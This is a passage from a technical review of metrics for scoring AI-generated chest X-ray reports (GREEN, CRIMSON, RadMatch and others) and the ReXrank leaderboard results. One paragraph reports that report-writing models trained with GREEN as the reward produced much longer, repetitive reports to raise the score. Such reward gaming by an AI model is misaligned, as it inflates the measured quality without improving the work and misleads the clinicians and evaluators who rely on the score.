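RadCliQ combines several of these metrics into one number that predicts how many errors a radiologist would count. Its developers first had six radiologists count the errors in 200 reports. They then fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum whose weights make the predictions as close as possible to the radiologists' counts. An early version used two inputs:

> predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph-F1

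Each input is measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The output is a predicted number of errors, so lower is better. The prediction is 1.64 errors for a report with average scores on both inputs, 0.56 for a report one standard deviation above average on both, and 2.73 for a report one standard deviation below average on both.

The later form of RadCliQ has four inputs: BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert vector similarity and RadGraph-F1. In May 2023 the developers updated their public code, *rajpurkarlab/CXR-Report-Metric* (2023), to calculate RadCliQ-v1, the version that leaderboards now use.

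RadCliQ-v1 can correct for weaknesses in the metrics it combines only if those weaknesses differ. Report A scores much higher than report B on BLEU and RadGraph-F1 and at least as high on disease labels, so RadCliQ-v1 almost certainly predicts fewer errors for A, even though A puts the effusion on the wrong side.

The reports used to fit the regression also differ from the ones it now scores. For each of 50 MIMIC-CXR exams, the developers picked the four existing reports closest to the reference under four different metrics. They used only the Impression sections, all written by radiologists. Today researchers mostly apply RadCliQ-v1 to Findings sections written by AI. The regression also counted every error equally, whether or not it could affect the patient.

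### Language models as judges

Recent metrics use a large language model, called the judge, to list the differences between the generated report and the radiologist's. The judge can recognize that the "slightly enlarged" heart in B means mild cardiomegaly, and that the single changed word in A matters.

In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to compare 100,000 pairs of reports, 20,000 from each of five methods. For example, some pairs were random, and some had a deliberate change to the presence, size, severity or location of a finding, much like candidate A. The researchers then trained a smaller open model, with 7 billion parameters, to reproduce GPT-4's answers. Hospitals can run this model on their own computers without sending patients' reports to an outside company.

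The judge looks for six types of error:

- a false-positive finding
- an omission
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison that the reference does not contain
- a missing comparison that describes a change since a prior exam

It sorts every error into clinically significant, meaning that it could change decisions about the patient's care, or insignificant, and lists the findings that match. Ordinary software then extracts the counts from the judge's answer and calculates the score:

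> GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

If no findings match, the score is 0. Insignificant errors don't affect the score. A has two matched findings (the enlarged heart and the absent pneumothorax) and one significant error, so its GREEN score is 2/3. B has three matched findings and no significant errors, so it scores 1. The template matches only on the absent pneumothorax and omits two findings, so it scores 1/3 if the judge considers both omissions significant.

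These values depend on how the judge reads the reports. A judge could count A's effusion as a matched finding with a location error, which gives 3/4, or as a false positive on the right and an omission on the left, which gives 2/4. For B, it might count the difference between "trace" and "small" as a severity error. Ostmeier and colleagues print a sample GPT-4 answer for a candidate report that changes "faint" to "subpleural" and "middle" to "dorsal" in the description of a lung opacity. GPT-4 commented only on the second change. It counted one significant location error and left the opacity out of the matched findings. Reading A's effusion the same way gives 2/3. Location was also the only error type for which GREEN's counts were further from the radiologists' average than those of any single radiologist or of GPT-4.

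The instructions to the judge are somewhat ambiguous. The judge is supposed to count omissions and false-positive findings, but the instructions also include the line "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports", which would exclude both error types if taken literally.

GREEN also rewards agreement on normal findings. If the reference and A both listed five more normal structures, A would have seven matched findings and one error, and its score would rise from 0.67 to 0.88 even though A still put the effusion on the wrong side. A model can exploit this. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which using GREEN as a training reward favored reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition.

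Judges are also slow. Ostmeier and colleagues measured about 1.06 seconds per report for GREEN when it processed several reports at once, compared with 0.015 seconds for ROUGE. At those speeds, scoring the 10,000 public test studies in ReXGradient would take about three hours with GREEN and two and a half minutes with ROUGE.

RadFact, developed by the MAIRA-2 team at Microsoft, uses a simpler test. A language model splits both reports into phrases with one finding each, then decides whether the other report supports each phrase. Precision is the share of the candidate's phrases that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's phrases that the candidate supports. A scores 2/3 on both, and the template scores 1/3 on both. B scores 1 on both if the judge accepts that a small left effusion supports "trace fluid at the left costophrenic angle". A strict judge might not,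 since the reference doesn't mention that angle. Each phrase is either supported or not, so a finding on the wrong side lowers the score as much as an invented one, and a missed pneumothorax lowers it as much as a missed old rib fracture.

In FineRadScore, the judge corrects each wrong line of the candidate and rates how serious the error was. The score combines the number of wrong lines with their severity, so it reflects both the editing work and the risk to the patient. Lower is better. A needs one correction, from "right" to "left", and B needs none. But the judge rates severity without explicit guidelines from doctors, as Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) observe in *CRIMSON*, and without full information about the patient.

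### CRIMSON and the weight of an error

Baharoon and colleagues designed CRIMSON to fill those gaps. The judge, GPT-5.2, receives the two reports and, when available, the patient's age and the Indication. It lists only the abnormal findings and weights each one using rules the team wrote with chest radiologists.

| Significance | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax (trapped air that presses on the heart) |
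| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate effusion |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib, correctly placed device |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related wear of the spine |

A finding's weight depends on the patient. Calcium in the wall of the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may be actionable in a 25-year-old.

If a finding appears in both reports, the judge checks its details, such as location, severity, size and certainty. A significant mistake in a detail adds a penalty of 0.5, and a negligible one adds nothing. Naming the wrong side is always significant, while writing "small" instead of "tiny" is negligible. A difference in nodule measurement is significant if it exceeds 2 mm for nodules under 6 mm, or 4 mm for larger nodules.

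A matched finding with weight w and total penalty e earns a credit of w × w / (w + e). Call the sum of these credits C, the total weight of the false-positive findings F, and the total weight of the reference's findings W. The score is:

> CRIMSON = (C − F) / W, if this is zero or more
>
> CRIMSON = −D / (1 + D), if it is negative, where D = F − C

The best possible score is 1, and bad reports approach −1 but never reach it. If no finding in the reference report carries any weight, a candidate report scores 1 if it has no false-positive findings and −0.5 if it has one urgent false-positive finding.

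Suppose the judge gives the effusion a weight of 0.5 and the mildly enlarged heart 0.25, so that W is 0.75. A puts the effusion on the wrong side, which halves its credit to 0.25. It gets the full 0.25 for the heart, so it scores 0.5 / 0.75, or 0.67. B scores 1. The template earns no credit and has no false-positive findings, so it scores 0. Baharoon and colleagues chose this zero point because they assume that a radiologist starts from a normal template and adds the abnormalities. A draft report with a negative score would therefore probably take more work to correct than the template would take to fill in.

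A's score again depends on the judge. If the judge considers the enlarged heart expected in this patient, the score falls to 0.5. If the judge treats the right and left effusions as two separate findings, C is 0.25, F is 0.5 and the score is −0.2, which would rank A below the template.

Under the partial-credit formula, a report whose only finding is on the wrong side scores w / (w + 0.5). That gives 0.67 for an urgent finding and 0.5 for an actionable one, so, oddly, a tension pneumothorax on the wrong side scores better than a nodule with the same error. Baharoon and colleagues justify partial credit by arguing that a partly correct finding still directs the radiologist's attention to the problem. This argument holds when a radiologist checks the draft against the image, but it is much weaker when an emergency doctor acts on the report before a radiologist has checked it.

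### RadMatch and the count of significant errors

CRIMSON's judge makes all its judgments in a single pass over the two reports, and nothing checks whether it skipped a finding. Corbière and colleagues, mostly at the Paris company Raidium, split the work into separate steps and stored the result of each, so a person can trace every error back to a pair of findings.

1. **Extraction.** A language model splits each report into single findings, normal ones included, and gives each a level of significance: critical, urgent, notable or routine.
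2. **Matching.** The model groups findings that concern the same abnormality in the same organ, even if the reports disagree about its side or whether it is present. Software checks that every finding is accounted for and repeats the step if one is missing.
3. **Grading.** Fixed rules and the language model compare the matched findings on ten attributes, including side, severity, diagnosis, certainty and change over time. A difference is major if it would change the patient's management and minor if the candidate is partly right.

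A major difference counts as an error, as does an omission or a false-positive finding. Leaving out a routine normal statement does not, because radiologists' habits vary. Each error takes the highest level of significance among the findings involved. The main score, sER, is the number of errors that are not routine:

> sER = Σₑ 1[level(e) is critical, urgent or notable]

The bracket equals 1 if error e is at one of those three levels and 0 otherwise. The sum has no upper limit, and 0 is the best score. Candidate A has one significant error, because the matching step pairs the left effusion with the right one and the grading step finds one major difference, the side. Candidate B has none if the judge treats the difference between "trace" and "small" as minor. The template has two, because it contradicts the reference on both the effusion and the heart.

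CRIMSON ignores missing normal findings, but RadMatch can count them as errors. Suppose the doctor ordered the X-ray to rule out a pneumothorax after a lung biopsy. If the report didn't say "No pneumothorax", RadMatch would count a critical error because the doctor's question was left unanswered.

Since sER counts only errors, padding a report with correct statements does not improve a model's score. The count is usually higher for sicker patients because they have more findings to miss, so averages from an intensive care unit and an outpatient clinic are not comparable. Corbière and colleagues recommend publishing the normal template's count for each dataset alongside the models' counts.

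The separate steps may not make the error count more accurate. When the team asked the same language model in one request for the number of significant errors, its answers agreed with radiologists about as well. The main benefit is a record that others can check. The steps take 7 to 13 seconds per pair of chest X-ray reports on two consumer graphics cards, or 0.6 seconds with 32 processes in parallel.

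### Reading the scores on ReXrank

The table gives the scores for the three candidates. It leaves out BERTScore, RadCliQ-v1 and RaTEScore, which need trained models to calculate, and FineRadScore, which needs the judge's severity ratings. The RadGraph-F1 values assume the extraction described above. The last four rows depend on the judge's reading, and CRIMSON also depends on the weights assumed above.

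| Metric | Better | A (wrong side) | B (reworded) | Normal template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | Higher | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L | Higher | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| CheXbert F1 | Higher | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RadGraph-F1 | Higher | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| RadFact | Higher | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| GREEN | Higher | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| CRIMSON | Higher | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| RadMatch sER | Lower | 1 | 0 | 2 |

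BLEU-2, ROUGE-L and RadGraph-F1 rank report B last, below a template that misses all the disease, while the four metrics that use a language model as a judge rank it first. Sensitivity to exact wording is probably why one extra pass through Boston reports doubled MAIRA-X's ROUGE-L score.

The ReXrank leaderboard reports BLEU-2, BERTScore, SembScore, RadGraph-F1, RadCliQ-v1, RaTEScore, GREEN and FineRadScore, among others. Higher is better for all of these except RadCliQ-v1 and FineRadScore, which measure errors. Leaderboards usually show RadCliQ-v1 as 1/RadCliQ-v1, so that higher is better.

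Some papers report RadCliQ-v1 itself, where lower is better, and others report its inverse, where higher is better. Mall and colleagues report RadCliQ-v1 itself for Harrison.Rad 1.5. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the inverse, on which its model, CheXLoc, scores 53.2% higher than MAIRA-2 on MIMIC-CXR. That means about 35% fewer predicted errors, since 1/1.532 is 0.65. The inverse also exaggerates differences between good models. A fall from 2.0 to 1.5 predicted errors raises it by 0.17, while a fall from 1.0 to 0.5 raises it by 1.

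Two scores are comparable only if the same code produced them. A strength of ReXrank is that it applies the same metrics to every model. RadEval offers the same code to anyone and adds statistical tests for whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would produce. It does not include RadFact or FineRadScore, partly because they rely on commercial language models. A company can withdraw such a model at any time, or change it, which may shift the scores even if the reports stay the same. Corbière and colleagues chose an open model, Gemma 4 31B, as the judge partly to avoid this, and they ask people to report the RadMatch version and the judge's name with every score.

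## What the benchmark scores show

When Google presented Med-PaLM M in 2023, developers usually evaluated their own report-writing models on MIMIC-CXR. These self-reported scores have changed little since. Google reported a RadGraph F1 of 27.2 for MedGemma 1.5 in 2026, compared with 26.7 for the 84-billion-parameter Med-PaLM M, though MedGemma 1.5 is a twentieth of the size.

Agreement on disease labels has also risen slowly. *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* lists published MIMIC-CXR results for 12 research models. R2Gen had an F1 of 0.276 in 2020, and the best of the 12, from 2025, has 0.359. For six of them, it is unclear how the developers averaged the score over the labels, and the choice of method can nearly double the result. A shared test that scores every model with the same code removes that problem, and ReXrank is the largest such test for chest X-ray reports.

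### The ReXrank Challenge

From December 2024 to March 2025, the ReXrank team ran an open competition on its private ReXGradient studies. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta et al., 2025) gives the results for 24 models, 16 already on the leaderboard and eight new submissions. Each model wrote the Findings for the same 10,000 studies from 67 US sites. The team ranked the models by the inverse of FineRadScore, so higher is better in every column below. The table shows eight of the 24 models.

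| Rank | Model | RadGraph-F1 | 1/RadCliQ-v1 | GREEN | 1/FineRadScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MedVersa | 0.202 | 1.008 | 0.532 | 0.475 |
| 2 | MAIRA-2 | 0.187 | 0.963 | 0.531 | 0.475 |
| 3 | Libra | 0.169 | 0.913 | 0.549 | 0.473 |
| 5 | CheXpertPlus-MIMIC | 0.131 | 0.778 | 0.517 | 0.471 |
| 6 | MoERad-IU | 0.247 | 1.018 | 0.494 | 0.468 |
| 15 | CheXagent | 0.080 | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
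| 22 | GPT-4V (general-purpose) | 0.138 | 0.629 | 0.497 | 0.428 |
| 24 | LLM-CXR | 0.029 | 0.507 | 0.044 | 0.326 |

The top ten models all score between 0.459 and 0.475 on the ranking metric, so their order means little. The order also depends on the metric. CheXpertPlus-MIMIC, a Stanford model, ranks fifth by FineRadScore but 17th by RadCliQ-v1, the leaderboard's default. MoERad-IU, a small model trained on IU X-ray, ranks sixth by FineRadScore but first by RadCliQ-v1, RadGraph-F1, BLEU-2 and RaTEScore.

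The team also scored every model on the three public datasets, where results depended heavily on training data. On IU X-ray, MoERad-IU scored best on five of the eight metrics. On MIMIC-CXR, the four models trained on IU X-ray finished 19th, 20th, 21st and 23rd.

A few entries in the public-dataset results look like mistakes. Two versions of the CXRMate model have identical MIMIC-CXR scores on seven of the eight metrics, although their scores differ on every other dataset. MAIRA-2 has a GREEN score of 0.194 on IU X-ray, although most models score between 0.5 and 0.7 on that dataset and MAIRA-2 ranks third on it by FineRadScore.

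An early version of the ReXrank leaderboard had ten models, with MedVersa first on all three public datasets. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their Microsoft model, UniRG-CXR, had taken the lead on all four datasets by February 2026. They also report that they trained it to optimize several of the leaderboard's own metrics.

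### Normal and abnormal studies

An average over 10,000 studies combines two very different tasks, reporting on normal studies and reporting on abnormal ones. On normal ReXGradient studies, 89% of MedVersa's reports had no significant error. On abnormal studies the figure was 43%, the highest of any model, and 12% met the stricter standard of no actionable error. MAIRA-2 did slightly better on normal studies (92%) and slightly worse on abnormal ones (42% with no significant error and 11% with no actionable error). These rates come from automatic comparison with the reference report, and no radiologist checked the drafts for the challenge.

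MedVersa's 89% means that about one normal study in nine got a draft with a significant error, presumably a false-positive finding in most cases. A template that reports every study as normal without using the image should do better, making almost no significant errors on these studies.

A model can also rank higher because it does well on easy studies. MoERad-IU's best result by far was on normal studies, where its 1/RadCliQ-v1 of 2.061 was the highest of all 24 models. On abnormal studies it scored 0.755 and ranked 13th by FineRadScore. Its training set, IU X-ray, consists mostly of normal exams, so the model had probably learned to write good normal reports and little else.

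Any overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of patients. If MedVersa had the same two rates in a clinic where 80% of the X-rays are normal, about 80% of its drafts would have no significant error. In an intensive care unit where 10% are normal, about 48% would.

### Differences between hospitals

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the 24 models separately at 30 of the sites. MAIRA-2 came first at eight of them and rarely fell below sixth. MedVersa, which ranked first overall, came first at several sites but 17th, 19th and 20th at three others. CXRMate was first at three sites and 21st at another.

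Part of this spread is probably noise. The 67 sites contributed about 150 studies each on average, and the leading models score so close together that a small change in score can move one of them ten places in the ranking. But chance is unlikely to explain MAIRA-2's steadiness over 30 sites.

The cause of the differences is unclear. The team lists patient populations, imaging methods and reporting styles as possible causes, but the data do not separate them. The team also suggests that varied training data make a model more consistent, with MedVersa and MAIRA-2 as examples and Libra as the contrast. The site rankings don't fit this explanation well, since the team names Libra and MAIRA-2 as the two most robust models, while MedVersa's rank varies widely between sites. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from testing candidates on a few hundred of its own studies than from the national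 average.

### Models against a normal template

ReXrank compares models with one another but includes no baseline that ignores the image. Corbière and colleagues added one in 2026, when they used RadMatch to audit ten chest X-ray models on the ReXrank versions of MIMIC-CXR, IU X-ray and CheXpert Plus. For each dataset, they gave every test patient the same Findings section, the one that appeared most often word for word in the normal training reports. On MIMIC-CXR, that text appeared in 1,136 of 62,101 normal reports. They also scored an empty report.

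The table gives the average number of significant errors per report. For MIMIC-CXR, it splits the total into findings the model missed or contradicted and findings it stated without support or got wrong. The table leaves out four of the ten models.

| Report writer | Type | MIMIC-CXR: missed | MIMIC-CXR: unsupported | MIMIC-CXR: total | IU X-ray: total | CheXpert Plus: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
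| CheXagent-2 3B | Specialist | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 | 0.47 | 2.29 |
| CheXOne | Specialist | 1.48 | 0.78 | 2.27 | 0.44 | 2.39 |
| MAIRA-2 | Specialist | 1.65 | 0.63 | 2.28 | 0.37 | 2.19 |
| Normal template | None | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 | 0.38 | 2.98 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Generalist | 1.78 | 0.84 | 2.62 | 0.62 | 2.73 |
| Lingshu-7B | Generalist | 1.95 | 0.82 | 2.77 | 0.39 | 3.48 |
| Empty report | None | 2.86 | 0.00 | 2.86 | 0.65 | 3.16 |
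| MedGemma 27B | Generalist | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 | 0.94 | 3.50 |

On MIMIC-CXR, reports from the best model, CheXagent-2, averaged 2.08 significant errors, about 18% fewer than the 2.53 in the template, which was written without looking at the patient's X-ray. CheXagent-2 correctly reported 49% of the significant findings in the reference reports, while the template got credit for 13%, mostly for normal statements that answered the doctor's question. The model's advantage in error count was smaller because it also added 0.63 unsupported or misstated findings per report.

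In the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the model did better than the template by more than chance would explain in six, was level with it in six, and did worse in 18. MedGemma 27B also did worse than the empty report on all three datasets. Corbière and colleagues attribute its poor results to chat-style answers and hedged findings that the reference does not support.

IU X-ray is an easy dataset, so its scores do little to distinguish the models. Its reference reports contain only 0.65 significant findings on average, and no model was significantly better than the template. The gaps are larger on CheXpert Plus, but with 62 studies, differences of a few tenths of an error could be due to chance.

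On MIMIC-CXR, the models' main failure is leaving out findings. When the five best models described a significant finding, they named the right diagnosis in 74% to 91% of cases. A radiologist editing such a draft would mostly have to add missing findings, which means reading the whole image, because the draft doesn't indicate where they are.

The exact counts should be treated with caution. Corbière and colleagues gave no model a prior exam, although MAIRA-2 was built to use one. If the reference describes a finding as "new" and the draft omits that word, the omission counts as an error. They also removed the last sentence of the MIMIC-CXR template after a first scoring, which they estimate raised the template's count by at most 0.05. The count also depends on the judge. On one fixed set of reports, the judges that agreed well with radiologists found between 2.16 and 2.63 significant errors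 on average, and that difference is as large as CheXagent-2's lead over the template. The same judge scored the template and all the models, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the exact counts.

### Generalists, specialists and general-purpose models

Only six runs beat the template, all by specialists: CheXagent-2, CheXOne and MAIRA-2, each on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus. In the ReXrank Challenge, by contrast, the generalist MedVersa tied with MAIRA-2 for the top score, but MedVersa was not among the ten models in the audit. Two larger generalists, MedGemma 27B and Lingshu-32B, made more errors on MIMIC-CXR than their smaller versions.

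The Harrison.Rad 1.5 report has a similar ordering on ReXGradient. Mall and colleagues used a score in which a language model decides whether a draft conveys the findings and diagnosis in the reference. The company's system, which can consult its other models, scored highest at 73%, compared with 67% for CheXOne, 65% for MAIRA-2, and 61% for each of the two sizes of MedGemma. On RadGraph-F1, the same system scored only 0.142, while CheXOne scored 0.238. The company argues that RadGraph-F1 tracks wording more than clinical correctness. That may be right, but the argument doesn't settle the question, because the company's system scores highest on the metric it prefers.

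Scores from different tables are hard to compare. The same report by Mall and colleagues gives MAIRA-2 a RadCliQ-v1 of 0.33 on ReXGradient. In the ReXrank Challenge, the inverse of its score was 0.963, which corresponds to a RadCliQ-v1 of 1.04. A different selection of studies is unlikely to explain a threefold gap, so the two teams almost certainly ran different code.

General-purpose models, the kind behind consumer chatbots, have done worse than medical models on most of these automatic scores. Liu and colleagues tested two of them, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, alongside medical models on three datasets. The figures are 1/RadCliQ-v1, where higher is better, and a dash means they did not report that model and dataset combination.

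| Model | Type | MIMIC-CXR, with prior exams | IU X-ray | Private US dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | Specialist | 1.07 | – | – |
| MedVersa | Generalist | – | 1.48 | 0.89 |
| MedGemma | Generalist | 0.84 | 1.48 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | General-purpose | 0.86 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 0.82 | 1.09 | 0.76 |

On MIMIC-CXR, Liu and colleagues also tested a baseline that reuses the patient's previous report unchanged. For patients with at least one earlier exam, it scored between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the number of exams. GPT-5, which received both the new image and the old report, scored between 0.89 and 0.93. Its lead over the baseline was 0.09 for patients on their second exam and between 0.02 and 0.06 for those on a later one. MAIRA-2 scored well above both, regardless of the number of exams. Most of the score for GPT-5 and MedGemma could therefore have come from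 reusing the old text.

GPT-5 also gets worse RadCliQ-v1 scores for not writing like an American radiologist. Four radiologists in the same study rated its reports higher overall than those of MedGemma and MedVersa, but RadCliQ-v1 ranks it below both models on IU X-ray and the private dataset. Its poor scores are therefore better evidence about its writing style than about its ability to interpret X-rays.

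Mall and colleagues tested the newer general-purpose models GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but did not include them in the ReXGradient report-writing comparison, so the evidence comes from related tasks. On one of these, a set of 12,103 multiple-choice or yes/no questions about chest X-rays, GPT-5.4 answered 77.5% correctly, about the same as the specialist CheXOne (77.6%) and close to Harrison.Rad 1.5 (79.0%). Gemini answered 67.9% correctly and Claude 59.5%.

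In the other test, the models had to describe the findings themselves. The company built 16 mock papers modelled on the UK's specialist radiology exam, each with 25 abnormal X-rays, just over half of them chest X-rays. A language model marked the answers out of 125, and the pass mark averaged 73. The median score was 86.5 for Harrison.Rad's full system, 44 for GPT-5.4, 38 for Gemini and 23 for Claude. None of the three general-purpose models passed any paper. GPT-5.4 could often pick the right answer from a list but failed to produce it without one, and models that write reports have no list to choose from.

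However, the settings favored the company's own model. Mall and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and limited Claude's answers to 100 tokens, about the length of an average Findings section at Stanford, while allowing the other two general-purpose models 512. The company also wrote the questions and the marking scheme.

A third comparison, Alibaba's *ClinFusion* (Yuan, Qian and colleagues, 2026), presents a generalist model for X-rays, CT, MRI and other images. The evaluator specifies which parts of the body the report should cover, and a language model counts the matched, missed and invented findings in those parts. The 8-billion-parameter ClinFusion had an F1 of 37.8 on CheXpert Plus and 57.3 on IU X-ray, against 31.9 and 46.5 for Hulu-Med, an earlier open generalist of similar size. Yuan and colleagues describe their models as level with or better than GPT-5.2, Gemini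 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a clear lead on CheXpert Plus. In one example with an enlarged heart and prominent lung vessels, Gemini, Lingshu and Hulu-Med all reported the X-ray as normal.

Microsoft, Harrison.ai and Alibaba each presented their own model and reported that it scored highest. The RadMatch audit is the most independent of the 2026 comparisons because none of the ten chest X-ray models it tested comes from Raidium, but it included no general-purpose models. Corbière and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer than any general-purpose model tested above, to judge other models' reports. The general-purpose scores in this section are therefore for models that their makers have already replaced.

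### Limits of the benchmark design

Each of these tests treats one radiologist's report as the truth, so a model can lose credit for reporting a real finding that the radiologist left out. Jeong and colleagues examine how the choice of reference report affects the evaluation. Neither the ReXrank Challenge nor the RadMatch audit scored a second radiologist's report on the same X-rays. Radiologists disagree with one another, so that report would not score zero errors either. Without its score, we can't tell how much of CheXagent-2's error score of 2.08 is due to the model's mistakes and how much a competent radiologist would also receive.

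Many models were also trained on reports from the same hospitals that supplied their test data. On the early ReXrank page, nine of the ten models listed for MIMIC-CXR have a star, which marks models trained on that dataset. UniRG-CXR was trained on 140,000 public ReXGradient studies, which come from the same supplier as the private test set. Outsiders cannot check whether the closed general-purpose models' training text included public collections such as IU X-ray.

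None of the scores accounts for what happened to the patient. If a model's report omits a pneumothorax, the error counts the same whether a radiologist corrects it before signing or an emergency doctor sends the patient home because of it.

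## Whether the scores measure clinical quality

Every benchmark score measures how closely a generated report resembles a radiologist's, as defined by a particular metric. Researchers have tested whether the scores reflect clinical quality by comparing them with the number of errors radiologists counted in the reports, rewording reports without changing their medical content, and training models on the scores to see what else improves.

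### Agreement with radiologists' error counts

The usual test of a metric starts with radiologists, who count the errors in a set of reports. Researchers then check whether the metric puts the reports in the same order, and express the result as Kendall's tau. They take every possible pair of reports and count the pairs that the metric and the radiologists order the same way (C) and the pairs that they order in opposite ways (D):

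> τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Four reports make six pairs. If the metric and the radiologists put five of those pairs in the same order, τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A τ of 1 means they order every pair the same way, and 0 means there is no relation between the two rankings. A τ of 0.5 means agreement on 75% of pairs, and 0.8 means agreement on 90%. Most of these studies use τ-b, which adjusts for ties, because many reports have the same number of errors.

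The best-known test set is ReXVal, the 200 reports on which the RadCliQ developers fitted their regression. In *Evaluating Progress in Automatic Chest X-Ray Radiology Report Generation*, Yu, Endo and colleagues (2022) compared the six radiologists' error counts with the metrics then in use. According to the review *Faithful AI in Medicine*, they found that BLEU and agreement on disease labels matched the radiologists poorly, while BERTScore and RadGraph-F1 were more reliable. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* reports a τ of about 0.51 to 0.53 for the latter two, which means that each metric ranked roughly three in four pairs of reports in the same order as the radiologists.

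Baharoon and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer metrics, counting only clinically significant errors. They calculated τ separately for each of the four groups of 50 candidate reports in ReXVal. For each metric, the table gives the lowest and highest of the four values and the result on RadJudge, a second test by the same team.

| Metric | τ on ReXVal | RadJudge cases passed (of 30) |
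|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.61–0.71 | 30 |
| GREEN | 0.62–0.70 | 10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.54–0.67 | 2 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.41–0.64 | 5 |
| BERTScore | 0.46–0.58 | 6 |
| RaTEScore | 0.39–0.57 | 8 |
| BLEU | 0.13–0.52 | 4 |
| CheXbert | 0.18–0.46 | 8 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.12–0.35 | 8 |

The two metrics that use a language model as judge score highest on ReXVal, but their results are too close to rank. CRIMSON leads in two groups and GREEN in the other two, by margins much smaller than the uncertainty with 50 reports. ROUGE-L, which only compares words, scores a little lower. GREEN and CRIMSON both agreed better with radiologists when the team ignored the final score and used only the list of errors. GREEN's plain error count reached 0.71 to 0.80, and CRIMSON's errors weighted by severity reached 0.77 to 0.80. Agreement improved partly because the radiologists' figure was also an error count.

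The low τ in the last row is odd, since RadCliQ's developers fitted it to these same counts. The team may have used the inverse, 1/RadCliQ-v1, as leaderboards do, which would produce a low τ. RadCliQ-v1 can drop below zero for very close matches, and the inverse then jumps from a large positive number to a large negative one, so the best reports get the worst scores. Jeong and colleagues avoid the inverse because it becomes unstable near zero.

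RadMatch does better on ReXVal. Corbière and colleagues report a τ of 0.79 for all errors, compared with 0.63 for GREEN and 0.65 for CRIMSON. GREEN's developers had estimated agreement between the radiologists at 0.81, so there is little room for a metric to improve on this test.

However, ReXVal is probably an easy test, because radiologists wrote all of its candidate reports. RadEvalExpert, a set that comes with the RadEval toolkit, is closer to how researchers use the metrics. It has 624 reports that three AI models wrote for 208 reference reports. On its significant errors, RadMatch's τ is 0.52, and no earlier metric reached 0.26, which would mean agreement on about 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Some of the drop from ReXVal may come from radiologists disagreeing with one another about these reports, but no figure for their disagreement has been published.

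In all these tests, radiologists compared the candidate with the reference report, not with the X-ray. A perfect τ would therefore mean only that a metric compares two texts as well as a radiologist does.

### RadJudge and RadPref

An error count gives every error the same weight, so Baharoon and colleagues also built two tests of overall judgment. One of them, RadJudge, has 30 cases in ten categories, such as paraphrases, measurement errors and findings whose importance depends on the patient's age. For each case, three chest radiologists agreed on a ranking of several candidate reports. A metric passes a case if it ranks the reports in the same order, or gives them nearly equal scores when the radiologists saw no difference. GREEN passed all three cases about location but none of those about patient context, normal findings or the weighting of errors by severity.

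CRIMSON's perfect result on RadJudge is weak evidence that it is the better metric. The same team designed both, and RadJudge's categories follow the rules the team had written into CRIMSON. Three of the cases depend on patient context, which the other metrics don't take as input. RadJudge is more useful as a list of what the older metrics miss.

RadPref, a fairer test, pairs each of 100 reference reports from ReXGradient with two candidate reports. MedGemma wrote some of the candidates, a language model edited others, and the rest are real reports picked at random or for their similarity to the reference. Three chest radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the reference). The team compared the difference between the two candidates' ratings with the difference between their metric scores. CRIMSON's scores agreed best with the radiologists'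 ratings, and nearly as well as the radiologists agreed with one another.

Corbière and colleagues used the same 200 candidates but took the radiologists' counts of significant errors as the target. RadMatch reached a τ of 0.63, and the best earlier metric was RadFact, at 0.53, not CRIMSON. Which metric looks best therefore depends on what researchers asked the radiologists. In each of these comparisons, the team that ran the test also found that its own metric scored highest.

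### Checking a metric's individual decisions

A metric can get the total number of errors about right while counting the wrong ones. To check for this, Corbière and colleagues asked three radiologists to review 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, with reports from 13 models and six normal templates. The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the pairings between findings in the two reports, 99.4% of the decisions that there was no error, and 93.6% of the errors RadMatch counted.

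The radiologists disagreed with RadMatch more about severity. Of 100 errors that RadMatch had called significant, they kept 75 and downgraded 25, and they upgraded 10 others, which lowers the count of significant errors by about 15%. If the same reduction applied throughout the MIMIC-CXR audit, CheXagent-2 would fall from 2.08 significant errors per report to about 1.8 and the normal template from 2.53 to about 2.2, so the model would keep its lead. Only 12 of the 60 studies were chest X-rays, and the rest were CT scans. The radiologists also saw each of RadMatch's decisions before judging it, which probably made them more likely to agree.

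Radiologists also disagree about severity. Two radiologists independently read each of 300 CT reports from the same team. The τ between them was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. A language model had inserted errors that the team intended to be significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. Any metric that counts "clinically significant" errors has to use a threshold that experts disagree about.

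### The same findings in different words

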